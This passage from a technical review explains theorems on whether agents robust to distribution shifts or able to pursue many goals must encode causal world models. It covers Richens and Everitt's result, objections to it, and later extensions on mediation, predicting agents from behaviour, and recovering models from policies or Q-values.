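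No fixed classifier can meet the condition if utility is accuracy, because an adversary who can force both the inputs and the label can make it wrong every time. An agent that knows the forced label is always right, so the classifier's regret is 1. A useful IntRob guarantee therefore always covers a narrower set of interventions than the theorem does, and by itself implies nothing about what the classifier has learned.

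The same is true of classifiers that use only causal features, which have the best worst-case performance under certain conditions. In the earlier two-group example, such a classifier had an accuracy of 0.84 when 0.95 was possible, so its regret was 0.11 even before anything changed. It encodes how the cause affects the label, but not what influences the cause.

Richens and Everitt point out that their result also covers an agent that achieves low regret without being told of the intervention, since it could receive the information and ignore it. For prediction, though, this agent would need another source of information about the change, such as recent cases with known labels, because the inputs of a single case can look the same before and after the change.

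### Objections

In the theorem, the agent learns of an intervention from outside the causal graph. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, which are part of the environment. This difference matters most when applying the result, because a system that adapts well when told of a change may fail to notice one on its own.

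*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan without being told whether or how its environment has changed. The agent assigns probabilities to both the current state of the world and the intervention that may have occurred, and updates them together. But this method starts from a causal model, so it does not show that an agent needs one.

The post also calls the term "world model" misleading. The theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but not whether the agent uses anything like that model internally. The post compares this to economists inferring a utility function from a person's consistent bets, though that person may never calculate utilities. This objection seems right, since a huge table listing the best decision for each intervention would also satisfy the theorem. Formally, Richens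 and Everitt claim that the policy contains the same information as the model.

A smaller complaint is that hiding an input from the agent is not really a local intervention. Hiding the input changes only what the agent sees, whereas forcing it to a constant would also change its other effects. The proof still works, but only if the agent is robust to hidden inputs as well as local interventions.

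### Decisions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment, such as an autonomous car, which changes the traffic around it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) give an algorithm for this case in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*. The algorithm uses the same switching points. In their example, a switch at q = 5/7 gives a probability of 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7.

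The algorithm needs optimal policies, and the observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects and what else affects them. The algorithm does not recover the probability tables of those variables, so for the car it would leave out the immediate effect of changing lanes. With several agents, one robust agent can be enough to recover the rest of the model, which an observer can then use to work out good policies for the others. The full paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), also applies the results to sequences of decisions by an agent that sees only part of its environment.

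### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

The theorems require an observer to see the agent's policies under many interventions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict after watching an agent in only one environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that environment.

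In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and doctors want to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything an observer has seen, but a different treatment is better for these patients under each model. The AI's expected advantage from choosing the second treatment, on a scale from −1 to 1, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

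Watching the agent in more environments can narrow the range. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any decision.

### New goals instead of new environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment, and each action leads to a new state with some probability P. If the agent can achieve goals with up to n steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, an observer can recover each P from its policy with an error of at most

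√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best policy for one-step goals can contain no information about the probabilities.

An agent needs more causal knowledge to handle new environments than to pursue new goals. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next usually do not show whether one variable, X, causes another, Y, within the same state. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing whether X causes Y, but it may need that knowledge if somebody intervenes on X.

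*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average across tasks, and allows agents to choose at random and to see only part of the environment. In some of the tasks, the agent chooses between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent switches from the bet to the lottery reveals the probability it acts on. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, the bound is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.05.

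Bets without lotteries show only whether an event is more likely than not. Nayebi also has to exclude sets of tasks in which one answer is almost always right, as with "always heads" when only X changes, because an agent that always gave that answer would have low regret without knowing anything else. Even perfect performance on Nayebi's tasks is not generally enough to determine counterfactuals, such as what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

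*World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes recovering models more practical with a test for whether an agent is competent at the goals that involve one particular transition between states. If it is, its policy determines an approximate probability for that transition, even if the agent is poor at other goals.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts a model of the environment from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of how well each action will serve a goal, instead of from its choices. For a simulated robot arm trained on four goals, the Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model of the arm's movements had an error of 0.00012. The arm's movements involve no chance. In a separate test on a simple maze, the number of goals used rose from one to 20 when movement became fully random.
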